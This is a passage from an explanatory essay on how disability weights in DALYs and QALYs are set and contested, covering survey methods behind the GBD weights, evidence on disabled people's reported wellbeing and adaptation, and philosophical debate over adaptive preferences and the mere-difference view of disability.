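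The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected to the design of the whole measure. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, had presented the value of time at different ages as one of several social choices that anyone designing such a measure has to make. He counted a year of life at 70 as 46% of a year at 25. He also applied a 3% discount rate, which made saving one life today worth as much as saving five lives in 55 years. Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found both the age weights and the discounting unacceptable, and the GBD dropped them in 2010.

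Their other complaint, which matters more for disability, was that measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources are separate tasks that need different information, and that the DALY's supporters had treated them as one. They wanted the weights to take account of resources at home and in society, because these can make up for part of a disability. Robberstad (2005), in *QALYs vs DALYs vs LYs gained*, gives the example of blindness, which is worse in Niger than in the United Kingdom because people in the United Kingdom get more support. On this view, blindness should have a higher weight in Niger.

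This is close to the social model, but it recreates the QALY Trap. A higher weight for blindness in Niger makes restoring sight there look more valuable, but it also makes saving a blind person from malaria look less valuable if a planner applies it to the years of life that treatment would add.

The second effect doesn't arise in the GBD's own accounts, because the GBD counts a disabled person's death as a loss of fully healthy years. Anand and Reddy (2019) point this out in a footnote to *The Construction of the DALY*. Their example is a permanent wheelchair user, with a disability weight of 0.5, who dies of tuberculosis at 40 and would otherwise have gone on using the wheelchair. Anand and Reddy regard the GBD's method as an oversight, but it treats disabled people's deaths as equal to everyone else's. Correcting it would halve the loss in their example.

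An analyst who compares treatments may make that correction. Esposito and Hassoun describe two people on their 60th birthdays. One has a disability weighted at 0.6 and will die of a heart attack without treatment. The other was healthy until a stroke, which will leave a disability weighted at 0.7 without treatment. Only one can be treated. If each would live another 20 years after treatment, saving the disabled person averts 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8 DALYs, and preventing the other's disability averts 20 × 0.7 = 14. A planner who averts as many DALYs as possible therefore lets the disabled person die. This is harsher than the double jeopardy in the liver case, because the other patient's life isn't at risk.

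### Asking who is healthier

Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, rebuilt the weights for the 2010 study. They surveyed the public instead of experts and replaced the trade-offs with a much easier question. Respondents read brief descriptions of two imaginary people, each in a randomly chosen health state, and said which of them was healthier, without having to judge whose life was more worth extending. The researchers asked 13,902 adults in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 more through an open website.

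The more people agree on which of two people is healthier, the further apart the two health states are. A regression model used 379,492 such answers to place 220 states on a single scale. But the answers only compared living people, so the scale had no point marked "as bad as death". To add one, respondents to a version of the web survey compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, for 30 of the states. This comparison was related to the old cure question, but the life-extension question, which had caused most of the offence, was no longer used.

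Some of the weights moved a long way:

| Condition | WHO's 2004 update | GBD 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 |
| Hearing loss, moderate to profound | 0.12 to 0.33 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Back pain had counted for a tenth as much as blindness and now counted for more than blindness. The new ranking is easier to reconcile with the mere-difference view, on which pain can make a life go worse but blindness alone does not. Treated paraplegia received a weight of 0.047. In the liver case, ten more years with paraplegia would therefore count as about 9.5 years instead of 8. The planner would still give the liver to the patient without paraplegia, because any weight above zero decides the case.

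Each survey's results had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the belief that cultures judge disability very differently. It is good evidence that people in Lima and on the Tanzanian island of Pemba rank short descriptions in much the same order, but they could all be wrong about what deafness is like. The household surveys also left out the questions about life-saving programmes, and Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether different countries would trade illness against death in the same way. That part of the scale depends on people who chose to fill in a web survey, 93% of whom had been through higher education.

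### Loss of health and loss of welfare

Along with the new question, Salomon and colleagues adopted a new definition, under which the weights measure only losses of health. A loss of health covers only how well the body and mind work, whereas a loss of welfare is whatever makes someone's life go worse. They say the 1990s study had not clearly separated the two. In their example, the same loss of health may reduce a person's welfare much more in a society without disability and health insurance than in one with both. They suspect that the change of definition explains part of the fall in the weight for blindness.

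This gives defenders of the weights an answer to one complaint. Killick adds up the weights for his own mild motor impairment, attention deficit disorder and mild depressive episodes and gets 0.2, or 5.4 lost years in the 27 he has lived. He remarks bitterly that he should feel fortunate to have a life still "judged to be relatively worth living". On the 2010 definition, the 0.2 is not a judgement of how worthwhile his life is, since someone can be less healthy than a neighbour and still have a better life.

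The answer works only if the weights leave welfare out, and there are several signs that they don't. The clearest is the weight for deafness, which Salomon and colleagues found surprisingly low in 2010. They wondered whether the description had left out something relevant, such as anxiety or depression. The revision for the 2013 study, described in Salomon (2015), rewrote 30 of the descriptions and added surveys in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) reports on those surveys. Killick notes that the new description of deafness mentioned social isolation, and that its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. This raised the yearly burden for every million deaf people from 33,000 DALYs to 215,000, with no change in anyone's hearing. Isolation also depends heavily on something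 outside a deaf person's body, namely whether the people around them can sign.

Disfigurement is another example. According to Killick, its description says that the person's appearance "makes others feel uncomfortable". In 2010 the most severe level, without any pain or itching, had a weight of 0.398, about twice that of blindness. Respondents were presumably counting the reactions of strangers as a loss of health. Salomon and colleagues themselves suspect that moral disapproval raised the weights for drug dependence. The weights also account for some differences in surroundings, such as access to treatment, but not others. Losing both legs has a weight of 0.494 without treatment and 0.051 with it, so a planner can count the benefit of good prosthetic care, but there is no similar pair of weights for living in a city with or without ramps.

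Ranking two living people by health is fairly natural, but the link to death is harder to defend as a fact about health alone. The weight of 0.195 for blindness means that about five years of blindness equal one year of life lost. Somebody has to decide how bad each is to make that comparison, and it is difficult to see how they could do so without considering how good life is for a blind person.

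The revision answers Arnesen and Nord's complaint about the interviews, since nobody has to rate disabled lives lower to take part any more. It does much less to change who is asked. Killick calls the results "hearsay" because mostly non-disabled people are guessing at conditions from a sentence or two, and larger samples don't change that. The GBD's 2015 study kept the "healthier" question for its 235 health states, according to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of 231 states from 37,318 people in Japan for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*

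In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) built weights for injuries from the reports of 29,770 injured people instead of from imagined descriptions. But the patients reported their health using the EQ-5D questionnaire, and turning those answers into a single number still requires somebody's value set.

### DALYs as a unit of goodness

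A narrower definition also limits the proper uses of the number, and users have not always kept within those limits. *Improving EA Communication Surrounding Disability* is a forum post by a disabled member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. The author sent a friend the conclusions of a project by the research group Rethink Priorities on comparing the welfare of different animals. The friend stopped reading at the statement that many of the movement's organisations "use DALYs-averted as a unit of goodness". The author doubts that the statement is accurate, since many of the most prominent groups don't rely directly or mainly on DALYs. GiveWell, for example, which recommends charities to donors, has its own moral weights.

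The post warns that stressing DALYs without context can drive away people who worry about the measure's history and possible misuse. In a later reply to a commenter, the author adds that DALYs are poorly suited to what Rethink Priorities wanted to express, such as how much a hen gains from leaving a cage. Under the definition used since 2010, caging a person would not obviously add any DALYs, because the prisoner might stay healthy.

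A charity that treats DALYs as a measure of welfare will take the 0.195 weight for blindness to mean that a blind person's life goes about a fifth worse, which the survey didn't measure. It will also miss improvements in welfare that leave the impairment unchanged. Suppose it pays for the hearing relatives of deaf children to learn sign language. The children may be far less isolated afterwards, but they are still deaf, so each still has the standard weight and the programme averts no DALYs. Since 2013 that weight has included some allowance for isolation, but the isolation counts as averted only if a treatment restores hearing.

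A similar problem arises when researchers put a price on DALYs. *Disease burden and economic impact of diagnosed non‐alcoholic steatohepatitis*, a study of a liver disease in five European countries, calculates "wellbeing costs" by multiplying DALYs, based on GBD weights, by a sum in euros for each year of life. This treats a measure of lost health as a measure of lost wellbeing without any new evidence about how patients' lives were going.

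*The hidden costs of Dutch dietary choices* values each DALY at €50,000 to €100,000, the range Dutch guidelines recommend for a QALY. The stated reasons are that the two units are near opposites and that their differences rarely affect conclusions. But the choice of disability weight would matter a great deal for blindness. At those prices, a year of blindness costs €30,000 to €60,000 with the old weight and €9,750 to €19,500 with the 2010 one.

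The forum post recommends choosing the unit to suit the question, with DALYs for health and WELLBYs for wellbeing. One commenter objects that the DALY is meant for comparing very different programmes, which becomes impossible if the unit keeps changing. This is a real drawback, because a charity with one budget must eventually decide how much health it would give up for how much wellbeing, but it can make that decision openly, with both figures in view. *New Summary Measures of Population Health and Well-Being* describes how HealthPartners, an American health plan, keeps the two figures separate, using DALYs for its members' current health and a survey for their life satisfaction.

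## Why many disabled people report good lives

The gap between outsiders' expectations and disabled people's own reports, known as the disability paradox, can be very wide. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a digest compiled by the campaign group Not Dead Yet, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rate their quality of life as average or better, while 17% of emergency staff rate it that highly. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (Stahl, 2025) cites a recent survey in which 82% of physicians thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

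The doctors and the patients could both be right. Most disabled people might have good lives even if their lives are, on average, somewhat worse than nondisabled people's, and the evidence points roughly that way.

### Reports from people already living with a disability

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named the puzzle in *The disability paradox*. They held loosely structured interviews with 153 disabled people, and a narrow majority (54.3%) of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. They interviewed only disabled people, so the study can't show how these answers compare with other people's.

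People's overall ratings of their lives may also be inaccurate, because people may hide their unhappiness or forget their bad days. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, therefore measured mood as it happened. They recruited 49 Americans with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and matched each with a healthy person of similar age and education and the same sex and race. For a week, participants carried a palm-sized computer that beeped at random times during the day. At each beep, they recorded their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

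The dialysis patients' average mood rating was 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the healthy people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Riis and colleagues then asked the healthy group to predict their mood if they were on dialysis. Their average prediction was −0.38, meaning they expected to be unhappy on balance, although the patients found their lives mostly pleasant.

With 49 pairs, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.23 but might have missed a smaller one. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined and filled in a short questionnaire reported an average mood of 0.74, so the volunteers don't seem to have been unusually cheerful.

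Locked-in syndrome is a much harder test. Damage to the brainstem leaves a person fully conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs, and in the classic form they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of the French association for the condition and could analyse 65 replies. Patients rated their wellbeing from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the syndrome). Forty-seven (72%) gave a rating of 0 or more, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy, and their median was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

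Bruno and colleagues suspect that the least happy members didn't reply. If every missing member was unhappy, the happy share would fall from 72% to 47 out of 168, or 28%. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered. Members also had to answer through helpers, which may have discouraged complaints. Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, although just four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

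These good reports seem to last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013. Nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the degree of handicap at the start was unrelated to quality of life at the end, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Familiarity doesn't seem to correct outsiders' estimates. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that even carers and relatives assume these patients' lives are worse than the patients say.

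### Following people as they become disabled

None of these studies recorded how the patients felt before they became ill. National panel surveys collect answers from the same people every year, so researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, and the results are less positive.

*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) used a British panel whose members rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. It counted people as disabled only if they were too sick or disabled to work, and as severely disabled if they also couldn't manage at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs or dressing. For 61 people with at least five years of continuous data, average satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability. It fell to 3.7 in the year the disability began and had risen to 4.1 two years later.

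To estimate recovery across the whole panel, they fitted an equation of this form:

life satisfaction = a × (disabled now) + b × (share of the last three years spent disabled) + c × (disabled now × that share) + other factors

The effect is a for someone newly disabled and a + b + c for someone who has been disabled for all of the last three years. For severe disability, the three-year effect is −0.600 − 0.055 + 0.249 = −0.406, so about a third of the original loss has gone.

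| | Effect in the first year | Effect after three years | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate disability | −0.41 | −0.20 | about 50% |
| Severe disability | −0.60 | −0.41 | about 30% |

Oswald and Powdthavee report that the psychologist Richard Lucas found essentially no adaptation using the same British survey and a German one. They attribute the disagreement mainly to statistical method. Their preferred model compares each person only with the same person in other years. When they tried a model closer to Lucas's, which also draws on comparisons between different people, they found no adaptation either.

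Oswald and Powdthavee's preferred model looks better suited to the question. People who became disabled were already less satisfied beforehand (4.8) than people without disabilities (5.3), and a comparison between people could mistake that earlier difference for a failure to recover. But Oswald and Powdthavee admit they couldn't explain all of the disagreement, and even their estimates show a lasting loss. Their definition of disability also excludes anyone with a job, so the results may be too pessimistic for the many disabled people who work.

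The loss tends to be larger when the disability is more severe. Lucas found that people with more severe disabilities ended up less happy, according to *Adaptation to disability*, a post about his study on the blog The Incidental Economist. Poole (2022), in a thesis on a later British panel, found that severity had the largest influence on how wellbeing changed after a disability began. Even a short-lived disability, if it was severe, lowered satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in its first year. Wellbeing also falls when disability begins in later life. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 Europeans in a survey of older people and found a substantial drop in three separate measures of wellbeing when participants first had difficulty with basic daily activities.

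People who become disabled early in life seem to rate their health better than those who become disabled later. In *Age at disability onset and self-reported health status*, Jamoom, Horner-Johnson and colleagues (2008) studied 11,905 disabled American adults. They found that people whose disability began after the age of 21 had roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times the odds of calling their health fair or poor as those disabled earlier, after allowing for current age. Some of this difference may reflect the conditions themselves, since arthritis and diabetes tend to arrive late and make people ill, whereas someone with cerebral palsy may be healthy. The study also found that the odds of reporting fair or poor health were nearly seven times as high for people unable to work as for people with jobs.

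Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, tracked 3,724 disabled Australians from 2011 to 2021 and sorted them by the course their scores took:

| Course of health-related quality of life | Share of the group |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 33.0% |
| Moderate and improving | 18.9% |
| High at first, then deteriorating | 11.6% |
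| Low throughout | 36.5% |

Among the types of disability, psychosocial disability was the strongest predictor. It multiplied the relative risk of being in the low group instead of the high one by about six, compared with 3.5 for physical and 1.5 for sensory disability. People with higher incomes were less likely to be in the low group. However, the study provides little evidence about the paradox, because its measure, the SF-6D, is a health questionnaire that gives lower scores for pain and poor physical functioning. Someone with a serious physical impairment would get a low score however satisfied they were with life.

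### Why outsiders and disabled people disagree

The simplest explanation is that outsiders underestimate how good life with a disability can be. When healthy people imagine paraplegia, they may focus on losing the use of their legs and overlook the friends, meals and television that would stay the same, an error psychologists call the focusing illusion. They may also fail to foresee that they would get used to the change. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test in which people recalled good and bad events from their past and considered whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg.

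If the disagreement comes from bad forecasts, the patients' weights are better, because the public's weights are based on a factual error. But Loewenstein and Ubel's team then had people do the same exercise, thinking about how well they would adapt, before a time trade-off, the method behind most QALY weights. It made no significant difference, and people were still willing to give up about as much life to avoid the disability. Perhaps one short exercise is too weak to change such answers. People may also want to avoid paraplegia for reasons other than unhappiness, in which case better forecasts of happiness would not make the public's weights match patients' reports.

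Forecasts can be too gloomy in this way only if people really do adapt, and the best way to test that is to follow them from before the disability begins. In the British panel, people seem to adapt, but only partly. In the locked-in survey, people who had been in the condition longer also tended to be happier, though Bruno and colleagues point out that unhappy patients may die sooner and leave the happier ones to answer. Where people do adapt, patients' weights are more accurate than the public's for a long-lasting disability, provided the sample includes people who acquired it recently. A weight taken only from people ten years into a disability would miss the bad first year, when the public's forecast may be closer to the truth. Whether a planner should trust satisfaction that people reach by adapting is a separate, moral question.

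Patients might instead be using the answer scale differently. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine a respondent who calls herself "a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". Researchers call this a response shift, a term that also covers changes in what a person values. If her standards have dropped and nothing else has changed, her rating fails to show a real loss, and the public's weights would be the better guide.

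Loewenstein and Ubel report a test of whether patients stretch the rating scale. They asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate one of the two diseases and 26 other misfortunes, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. Patients who had stretched the scale would have rated everything higher, but these patients didn't. They also ranked their own disease as less severe relative to the other misfortunes than healthy people did, and stretching a scale can't change the order of the items on it.

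Patients might also exaggerate their satisfaction to please their doctors. To test this, Loewenstein and Ubel's team telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that their clinic was calling and half that the call was for a general local survey. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life. Changes in how people use words still play some part, since the team found that older and younger people mean different things by "perfect health". Oswald and Powdthavee argue that disabled people can't have fundamentally changed how they use the rating scale, because they go on reporting a loss of satisfaction for years. That rules out a complete change, but a partial one could still explain some of the recovery in Oswald and Powdthavee's data.

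Income and support could also explain why some disabled people do well and others don't. In *Explaining the disability paradox*, Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012) examined this using a telephone survey of 18,760 Swiss people. They drew a graph that links two factors only if they remain related after controlling for all the others. Impairment was linked to how healthy people felt only through circumstances such as social support, marriage and paid work, and then through difficulty with everyday activities. On this account, a wheelchair user with good support may feel as healthy as anyone else, while an isolated one with the same impairment may feel unwell.

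This fits the social model well, but the study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It surveyed people only once, so it can't show what caused what, and it measured perceived health instead of life satisfaction. It also counted tiredness, poor sleep and a high body mass index as impairments, so over 70% of the sample had one. An Australian study by Emerson and colleagues is more relevant. *Three-year trajectories of global perceived quality of life for youth* reports that people in that study who had been disabled earlier had lower wellbeing, but the difference disappeared once the researchers compared people in similar social circumstances. On the other side, Lucas's results held up after he allowed for changes in employment and income, and Bruno and colleagues found no link between income and happiness in locked-in patients.

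A better test would give some disabled people more money or personal assistance and follow them alongside others still waiting for it. If support explains most of the variation, neither set of weights measures impairment well. Patients' weights would at least reflect real circumstances, but they would fall when a government cut home care, and a planner would mistake the cut for a worse impairment.

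*A Matter of Taste?* (Pols and Limburg, 2015) suggests that when disabled people judge their lives, they are answering a different question from the one they answered in advance. The study followed Dutch people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body and kills half of patients within three years of diagnosis. Many patients eventually need a feeding tube through the stomach wall, and most dread it. Piet, one of the patients, had said he wouldn't want to go on living if he needed a tube. But he had felt the same about a wheelchair, and now he asks his wife to push him in one so that they can go out together. Mr Jansen refused the tube until he almost choked to death at a meal, and then he looked forward to having it. Pols and Limburg argue that this is different from a response shift, in which a patient's values change. Jansen's values needn't have changed, because the tube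 now solved a problem that he hadn't had before.

Some argue that once a disability has become a fact of life, people stop comparing their life with one that doesn't include it. A healthy person doing a time trade-off has to make that comparison. Mrs Ralphs can't get out of bed, but when she talks about the quality of her life, she mentions the birthday party her children gave her and not her disease. Symptoms such as nausea and fatigue still matter when they stop a person enjoying anything.

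Pols and Limburg interviewed only 11 patients and drew on a colleague's observations and interviews of 28 more, so they can show how some people reason but not how common that reasoning is. Researchers could find out by having a larger group think aloud while answering, or by asking patients directly for the comparison. Riis and colleagues did something close to the second. Their patients rated their mood in a typical week at 0.61, but estimated that it would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease. So patients do report a loss when asked to compare. The locked-in patients also had to compare the present with their best years, and most still gave a positive answer, though their typical +3 is some way short of +5.

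If Pols and Limburg are right, each set of weights suits a different decision. Patients' accounts of their lives are the better guide to whether extending those lives is worthwhile, while a comparison with life without the disability is the better guide to the value of a cure.

### What patients' weights do to the value of a cure

Patients' weights are usually higher than the public's, so using them might seem to help disabled people across the board. But the QALY Trap applies here too, because a higher weight leaves less for a cure to add. Riis and colleagues mention an older study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people put it at 0.39. Suppose one programme gives a patient ten more years on dialysis, and another gives full health to a patient who would have lived those ten years on dialysis anyway:

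| | Public's weight (0.39) | Patients' weight (0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years on dialysis | 3.9 QALYs | 5.6 QALYs |
| Ten years of dialysis replaced by full health | 6.1 QALYs | 4.4 QALYs |

A planner who can fund only one programme chooses the cure when using the public's weight, but chooses to extend life when using the patients' weight. Someone campaigning for dialysis patients would want the patients' weight used to value extending life and the public's weight used to value the cure.

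The effect is even greater if the weight is based on daily mood. The patients in Riis and colleagues' study were almost as cheerful as the healthy group, so a planner who counted only mood would see very little benefit in a kidney transplant. Loewenstein and Ubel warn that such a planner might also treat a rise in the number of people with paraplegia as neutral and spend less on preventing spinal injuries.

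Patients still want cures. Loewenstein and Ubel's team asked people with a colostomy, whose bowel empties into a bag, to imagine having 120 months left to live. The median patient would give up 18 months to have a normal bowel again, although these patients' moods were similar to other people's. That implies a weight of 102/120 = 0.85, so curing a colostomy for ten years is worth 1.5 QALYs. A weight based on mood would make it worth almost nothing. In earlier research, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys, which implies a weight below 0.5. An agency that uses patients' weights therefore still has to choose what to ask them.

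Loewenstein and Ubel think contented patients make these trades because people value being able to do things and finding meaning in their lives, as well as feeling cheerful. Patients may also overestimate the benefits of good health. The dialysis patients guessed that they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people in the same study averaged 0.83. If that mistake explains the trades, patients overrate cures for much the same reason that the public underrates life with a disability. Both explanations could be partly true, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

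Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither happiness nor choice is enough on its own as a measure, and that evaluators will have to combine them differently in different cases. One way would be to value extra years by what patients say about their lives, and cures by what patients would give up to have them. The two values would then no longer depend on a single weight, but the problem of Alice and Beth would arise whenever a treatment changed both the length and the quality of a patient's life.

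## Adaptive preferences: should contentment with disability be discounted?

Even if disabled people who report good lives mean what they say and remember their days accurately, a critic can object that they are satisfied only because they have learned to expect less. An adaptive preference is one that someone formed by adjusting to limited options, and some philosophers think such preferences are a poor guide to that person's good. If they are right about disability, a planner has a reason to set aside even carefully collected patient ratings. Barnes, who defends the mere-difference view, makes the best-known argument against doing so in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009).

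### The fox and the widows

The idea of adaptive preferences goes back to the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster, whose 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes he wants and decides they are too sour for foxes. Elster objects to how this preference formed. The fox changed his mind without noticing, and for a reason unrelated to how the grapes taste. If he had deliberately cultivated a liking for sweeter fruit on a lower branch, his new preference would not be faulty.

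The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people's well-being should not be judged by how satisfied they are, because people adapt to deprivation. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts his main example. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although more of the widows were malnourished. A government that relied on these answers would have prioritized the men for medical care. Sen wrote that someone who is hungry and ill can still be happy if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

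Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what people have a real opportunity to do and be. Nussbaum listed central capabilities, such as bodily health and close attachments, that she thinks everyone is entitled to. She thinks Elster was wrong to judge a preference by how it forms. Most adults have given up on becoming opera stars without consciously deciding to, and that is often a good thing, so unconscious adjustment can't be the problem in itself. On her account, a preference is suspect because of its content. If people have grown used to living without something on the list and say they don't want it, she thinks their preference shouldn't count when society decides what everyone is owed.

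Sen and Nussbaum were thinking of hunger and the subordination of women. Applied to disability, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Many disabled people say that they are content and would not choose to be non-disabled.
2. Their disabilities put some valuable things, such as music or walking, out of reach.
3. People tend to stop wanting what they can't have, often without noticing.
4. So these people are content because they have adjusted, and they would be content even if they had lost something important.
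5. So their contentment is no evidence that they are as well off as anyone else, and a planner may discount it.

The first three steps are plausible, and surveys that followed people as they became disabled give the third some support, but step 4 is weak. Everyone adjusts to what they can't have, and we usually trust the preferences that result. A woman who once hoped to play professional basketball and now enjoys teaching isn't deluded about teaching. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. To show that a disabled person's contentment is unreliable because they have adjusted, a critic must add the premise that they have settled for something worse.

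### Barnes's replies

Barnes objects to that addition in both the 2009 paper and her book *The Minority Body* (2016). Disabled people's testimony was supposed to help answer whether disability makes a life worse. A critic who assumes that it does, and then explains away the testimony of everyone who disagrees, has not used that testimony to answer the question.

This objection fits Nussbaum's early work best. Her first lists included the use of all five senses, which no blind or deaf person could have. Since about 2000 she has asked only that people be able to use their senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). The change in wording would turn a blind woman's love of her life from a suspect preference into a sound one, even though nothing about her has changed. Whether a preference is judged adaptive must therefore depend heavily on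 who writes the list.

Barnes's second reply is that the same five steps would discredit people we now believe. In the 1950s most people thought it obvious that a gay man's life was worse than a straight man's. They could have argued that he had no prospect of marriage and had got used to this, so his happiness was not evidence against their view. Someone in the thirteenth century could have dismissed a woman's contentment with being a woman in the same way.

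Barnes still needs to explain why we may distrust a kidnap victim's fondness for the kidnapper. As Begon reports it, Barnes distinguishes facts about who a person is, such as their sex, sexuality or disability, from wrongs that other people do to them, such as an abusive marriage. On this view, we should trust people's contentment with such facts but may distrust their contentment with such wrongs.

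Barnes also thinks that dismissing disabled people's testimony usually wrongs them. Fricker (2007) named this kind of wrong in *Testimonial Injustice*. It occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give "a deflated level of credibility to a speaker's word", as when police officers disbelieve a witness because he is black. The officers treat him unfairly as someone who knows things. People may be doing something similar when they accept a non-disabled neighbour's statement that she is happy but look for a hidden explanation when a disabled neighbour says the same.

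Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, supports this by arguing that majorities have often misjudged how well marginalised groups live, as they did with gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s, and that these mistakes did serious harm. She doesn't claim that disability activists are infallible, but she argues that anyone who overrules them needs very good reasons, not just a feeling that they must be wrong.

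### How much testimony can establish

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, shares Barnes's sympathies but thinks that her comparison with gay people and women proves less than Barnes supposes. A sceptic about disability doesn't believe that being gay or female is worse than being straight or male, so she has no reason to discount gay people's or women's reports that they are happy. Other people could misuse the argument in those cases, but that doesn't make the sceptic's use of it wrong.

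Marsh then considers hermits who live alone by temperament and say they miss nothing by having no friends. Many people would doubt them. Yet if past mistakes about minorities are a reason to believe disabled people, they are also a reason to believe hermits. Each side's argument therefore also applies to cases where that side would not want to accept the conclusion. Barnes's first reply holds up better against this objection than her second, because the sceptic still has to show, without relying on intuition, that disability is bad.

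It also matters what exactly the disabled person is claiming. Marsh separates three statements:

- I value being disabled and wouldn't wish it away.
- My disability doesn't make me worse off.
- Disabled people in general are no worse off than other people.

A deaf woman can judge far better than a stranger whether the first statement is true of her. The second compares her life with one she may never have led. Marsh feels sure that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota, but he admits that he probably doesn't know this. Hearing people who say they would be miserable if they were deaf are in no better position to know. The third statement is the hardest to support with testimony, because the testimony is mixed. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break easily, as writing that whatever good has come of living with her condition,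 "the disorder itself is not good".

A planner deciding whether to extend someone's life needs little more than the first statement. So even if disabled people can't reliably compare their lives with those of non-disabled people, that is no reason to count their years for less.

The sceptic's position is also hard to apply consistently. Marsh points out that people aren't clearly much happier than they were a century ago, despite living longer and being richer, and that most of us cheer up fairly quickly after misfortune. If adaptation makes testimony worthless, then nearly everyone's testimony is worthless, including that of the healthy people who supply the public's quality weights.

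### Would it be permissible to cause a disability?

Barnes's opponents don't rely only on intuition to argue that disability is bad. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that if each disability were neutral by itself, a person who had all of them would be no worse off than anyone else. He thinks nobody can believe that, so he concludes that each disability must be at least somewhat bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people can reach most of life's important goods by several routes. A blind person can find beauty in music, and a deaf person can find it in painting. A town can lose one of its three bridges without much trouble, even though losing all three would cut it off, so McMahan can't infer the harm of each loss from the harm of all of them together. But a town with two bridges is more likely to be cut off by the next flood. Similarly, someone with fewer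 routes to a good may have to work harder for it and is at more risk of losing it, so a modest version of McMahan's conclusion may still hold.

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue that disability would reduce people's good options even if there were no prejudice. They point out that a hearing person can learn to sign, whereas a deaf person can't listen to classical music. Barnes objects that they ignore experiences particular to deaf people. She also denies that having more options reliably makes a life better, since nobody thinks Scrooge is better off than Bob Cratchit just because he is rich.

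Their main objection, a familiar one, is that the mere-difference view would make it acceptable to disable someone. *Elective Impairment Minus Elective Disability* reproduces a case Barnes invented to test this. Amy and her friend Ben are playing with lasers in a lab, and Amy carelessly blinds him. When he confronts her, she tells him that she has done nothing wrong, because being disabled is no worse than being non-disabled.

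*Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (Barnes 2014) argues that Amy's excuse fails even if she is right about disability, because she interfered with Ben's life without his consent and forced him through the hard process of changing how he lived.

Ness and Barclay (2023), in *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter*, describe what gaining or losing a disability involves. Someone who goes deaf as an adult partly loses their native language, may have to change careers, and has to learn a sign language that their family and friends may not know. The compensations arrive late, because it takes time to learn to sign well enough to enjoy it. Losing a disability can be hard too. Mike May, who went blind at three and had his sight restored at 46, found the flood of new information exhausting for months.

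Kahane and Savulescu reply with the case of a bystander who sees a stranger unknowingly run a great risk of becoming disabled and does nothing. The bystander hasn't interfered with anyone, yet most people would say that he acted wrongly. Ness and Barclay have a good answer for adults, which is that the bystander allowed a serious harm, the transition to disability, when he could easily have prevented it.

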